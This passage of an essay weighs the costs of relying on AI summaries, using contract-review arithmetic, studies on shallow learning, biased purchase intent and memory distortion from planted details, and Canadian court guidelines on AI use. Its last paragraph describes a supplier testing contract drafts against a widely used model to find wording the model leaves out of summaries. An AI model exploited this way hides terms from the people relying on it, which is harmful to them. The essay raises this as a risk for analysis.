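Users can also usually check a summary without reading everything. In the earlier example, the team asked the model about each unlisted contract separately and recovered six of the eight missing clauses after opening 16 contracts. Reading the 966 extracts at ten seconds each would take a lawyer 2.7 hours, and opening the 16 contracts would take about another hour. The check would therefore cost roughly $560, or $94 for each clause recovered, plus the model's fees. Reading the remaining 950 contracts to find the last two clauses would cost at least $4,750 for each one found.

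Whether the team is over-relying on the list depends on how much a missed clause would cost in a given sale. If it would cost $1,000, the team can reasonably decide not to read the folder, but skipping the $560 check would be over-reliance. If it would cost $10,000, the team should do the check and then read the rest, because finding even one of the last two clauses would cover the $9,500 cost of reading.

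The average harm from missing a clause has to include rare, large losses. If 39 of the 40 clauses are harmless to miss and missing the other would cost $400,000, the average is $10,000 a clause. A company that could not survive a $400,000 loss should pay for more reading than that average suggests, for the same reason that people insure their houses.

The person who saves time by relying on a summary may not be the one harmed by its errors. When a clinic uses a model to summarise medical records, its doctors save time, but the patient suffers if the summary omits an allergy. If the clinic considers only the consequences for itself, it will check too little, even if its trust is perfectly calibrated.

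### Evidence of harm from summaries

The rule requires a figure for harm, but experiments so far have measured how summaries affect readers' knowledge, choices and memories more than how much harm omissions cause.

The largest body of evidence concerns learning. *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (Melumad and Yun, 2025) reports seven experiments with 10,462 participants. People who learned about a topic from a model's synthesis developed shallower knowledge than people who used ordinary web search, even when the core facts were the same. Melumad and Yun attribute this to the form of the answer, since people who follow links have to find and combine the information themselves and people who read a summary don't.

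In one experiment, described in infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025), participants wrote advice after their research, and 1,501 evaluators rated it without knowing which method the writer had used. They found advice based on model answers less helpful, informative and trustworthy than advice based on web search, and were less willing to follow it. PsyPost's *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* cautions that the participants were paid regardless of how good their advice was. People with something at stake might have worked harder.

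Melumad and Yun used web search as their comparison, but someone who gives a model 2,000 pages was probably never going to search through them. Even so, shallow knowledge could weaken one of the few defences against omissions, an expert's sense of what a document should contain. A lawyer who reads only summaries of contracts may be slower to develop that sense, though Melumad and Yun did not test this.

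Summaries can also change what people choose. In a 2025 experiment by Abeer Alessa and colleagues, reported in Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something*, 70 people read either original product reviews or a model's summaries of them. When the reviews were positive, summary readers said they would buy the product 83.7% of the time, compared with 52.3% for readers of the originals. Separately, the study found that models changed the sentiment of the reviews in 26.5% of cases.

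If summaries of product reviews lose qualifiers, as summaries of medical research do, we would expect a drop in reservations. But the experiment can't show that the summaries led people to worse choices, because nobody bought or used anything. A favourable summary may also be fair when the reviews are favourable. The sample was small and the stakes were low.

Summaries can also hide how divided a debate is. *First Impressions* (2026), a study of AI summaries in online shopping, cites research by Govers and colleagues in which summaries of polarised social media discussions led users to think the discussions were balanced.

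For *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation* (2026), Mattea Sim, Yael Eiger and Tadayoshi Kohno asked ChatGPT and Gemini for factual summaries of two animated clips, each showing a car hitting a pedestrian. On average, the summaries left out 51.6% of the central details, according to The National's *AI-generated summaries can manipulate memories, study says* (2026). Nineteen of the 20 summaries did not mention the collision.

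The summaries were of 25-second videos, so the omission rate is almost no evidence of how models summarize text. *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (SmarterArticles, 2026) identifies the Gemini model as 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and fairly old one. The researchers also used a single prompt.

In the second, more relevant part of the study, participants watched one of the clips and returned 24 to 48 hours later to read a summary of it. They then answered questions about the video, including whether the car had approached a stop sign or a yield sign. Among those whose summary named the right sign, 83.6% answered correctly, compared with 44.8% of those whose summary named the wrong one. The researchers had edited the misleading summaries to swap the signs, so the experiment measured the effect of a planted false detail, not of an omission or the models' own mistakes.

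Telling participants that an AI had written the summary did not significantly protect them, according to Techno-Science's *ChatGPT can alter your memories*.

Some evidence suggests the effect extends to text. Deccan Herald's *AI doesn't just lie, it can make you believe it* describes another study in which deliberately dishonest AI summaries or chatbots gave people false memories of a story they had read. All of these participants had seen or read the original. Someone who has never opened the documents has no memory of them that a summary could distort, or that might lead them to question it.

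### Why harmful omissions seldom come to light

None of these experiments traced a financial loss or an injury to a detail missing from a summary of someone's records. Incident reports may also miss such cases, because they are better at capturing errors that people can see.

Ibrahim and colleagues examined 1,339 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, covering 2015 to 2025. They defined over-reliance as using an AI system without adequate verification or supervision, and counted an incident when three language models all gave it that label. The number of such incidents rose as AI spread, and their share of all reported incidents remained substantial. The count covers every kind of AI system and does not separate omissions from other errors. It also includes only failures that someone noticed and reported.

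Fabrications are much easier to notice. Ibrahim and colleagues cite a case in which lawyers filed a brief citing six court decisions that did not exist. In March 2026, the newspaper La Presse found references to non-existent case law in a Quebec judge's decision, which raised the question of whether the judge had used AI.

Checking the citations in a brief won't reveal that it leaves out the one precedent that would have won the case. The client may lose and blame the law or the judge. Even if someone finds the precedent, the omission will look like an ordinary oversight by a busy lawyer. To trace it to a summary, they would need to know that the lawyer had used one, get a copy and compare it with the source.

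Harmful omissions often go unnoticed. Slaw's *Generative AI and Self-Represented Litigants in Canada* (2025) points out that courts have no reliable way to tell whether people without lawyers used AI in their filings and failed to disclose it, unless something goes wrong and the AI-generated material is visibly faulty. A low count of harmful omissions in public records is therefore weak evidence that omissions are harmless, for much the same reason that fifty good reports are weak evidence that a model is reliable. The low count isn't evidence that the harm is large, either.

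### Where courts draw the line

Institutions have to set rules before they have good data on errors or harm. On October 20, 2026, the Canadian Judicial Council, which oversees the country's federally appointed judges, published the second edition of its guidelines on AI in courts. Droit-inc's *IA : le Conseil canadien de la magistrature trace la ligne rouge* (2026) describes three categories of use.

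| Category | Examples |
|---|---|
| Permitted | Organising documents, building chronologies from undisputed facts, producing summaries that the judge verifies afterwards |
| High-risk, requiring independent verification | Spotting inconsistencies in the evidence, identifying ranges of sentences or damages |
| Prohibited | Deciding questions of law or fact, assessing credibility, ruling on guilt or sentence |

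The categories depend more on what the judge does with the output than on how often the model is right. A judge may use a summary as an introduction to the file, but may not use the model to decide what the file proves. Quebec's courts had issued similar rules that September. According to Global News' *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges' reasoning*, judges there may use AI to locate information in specified sources if they verify the result, and they remain responsible for any mistake and cannot attribute it to the tool.

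Some courts draw the same distinction for their staff. A Canadian Lawyer survey describes a court where law clerks may use AI-generated case summaries from the legal database CanLII to get oriented in a case, but may not cite them.

This approach puts the most checking where mistakes would do the most damage, in line with the cost rule. Its weakness is that verifying a summary can miss omissions. A judge who checks every sentence against the file may still not know about an affidavit the summary left out. The high-risk category has a similar gap. If a model points out an inconsistency between two witnesses, the judge can compare their statements, but if it reports none, the judge has no particular statements to compare. Treating that as a sign that the evidence is consistent would be over-reliance.

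*Canadian Judicial Council releases AI and digital evidence guidelines* (Mach, 2026) explains that the guidelines also do not usually require individual judges to disclose their use of AI. A party may therefore never learn that a judge started from a summary. Courts as institutions, however, must be open about which systems they use and how they evaluate and supervise them.

But judges can rely on summaries a little more safely than the contract team can, because other people in the case have read the documents. Each side knows its own evidence, and a lawyer who sees that the judge overlooked a key affidavit can raise it on appeal. That protection weakens for people without lawyers, and it disappears if the lawyers on both sides also worked from summaries.

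### When many people miss the same detail

In the sale of the company, the buyer's lawyers will also look for change-of-control clauses. Suppose each side's review misses a fifth of the 40 clauses. If the two sides' misses are unrelated, there is a 4% chance that both miss a given clause, so both should overlook only one or two. If both sides use the same model and it misses the same clauses each time, both overlook the same eight, and the second review adds nothing even though each side's recall is unchanged.

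Suppose ten companies sign a supplier's standard contract, and each has its own lawyer with a 25% chance of missing an unusual clause. If the lawyers' mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about one in a million. If the companies instead all use one model that has the same 25% chance of missing the clause and gives everyone the same answer, the chance that all ten miss it is 25%. The expected number of companies that miss the clause is 2.5 either way, but with separate lawyers, somebody will almost certainly notice it and could warn the others.

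Ibrahim and colleagues warn that when many organisations buy the same system, a shared weakness can amplify failures across all of them. They cite work on "algorithmic monoculture" by Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan. In 2021, the pair showed mathematically that a group can make worse decisions overall when everyone adopts the same algorithm, even if it is more accurate than what any member used before. A firm can therefore be right to rely on the best available model while the firms together lose some protection. The cost rule leaves out this loss because each firm counts only its own missed clauses.

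Two users of one model will miss some of the same things but not all of them, because they word their requests differently, upload files in different formats and may get different answers to identical prompts. Different models also tend to miss the same oddly worded clauses. Human reviewers share blind spots too, since many trained on the same checklists.

One advantage of sharing a model is that its developer can fix a weakness for every user at once. This happened with Claude Code in April 2026, after enough users noticed and reported that the tool had declined. When a summary misses a clause, though, there may be nobody who notices and reports it.

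When a model is widely used, a supplier that wants its customers to miss a clause can also run drafts of the contract through that model and keep the wording that the model leaves out of its summaries.
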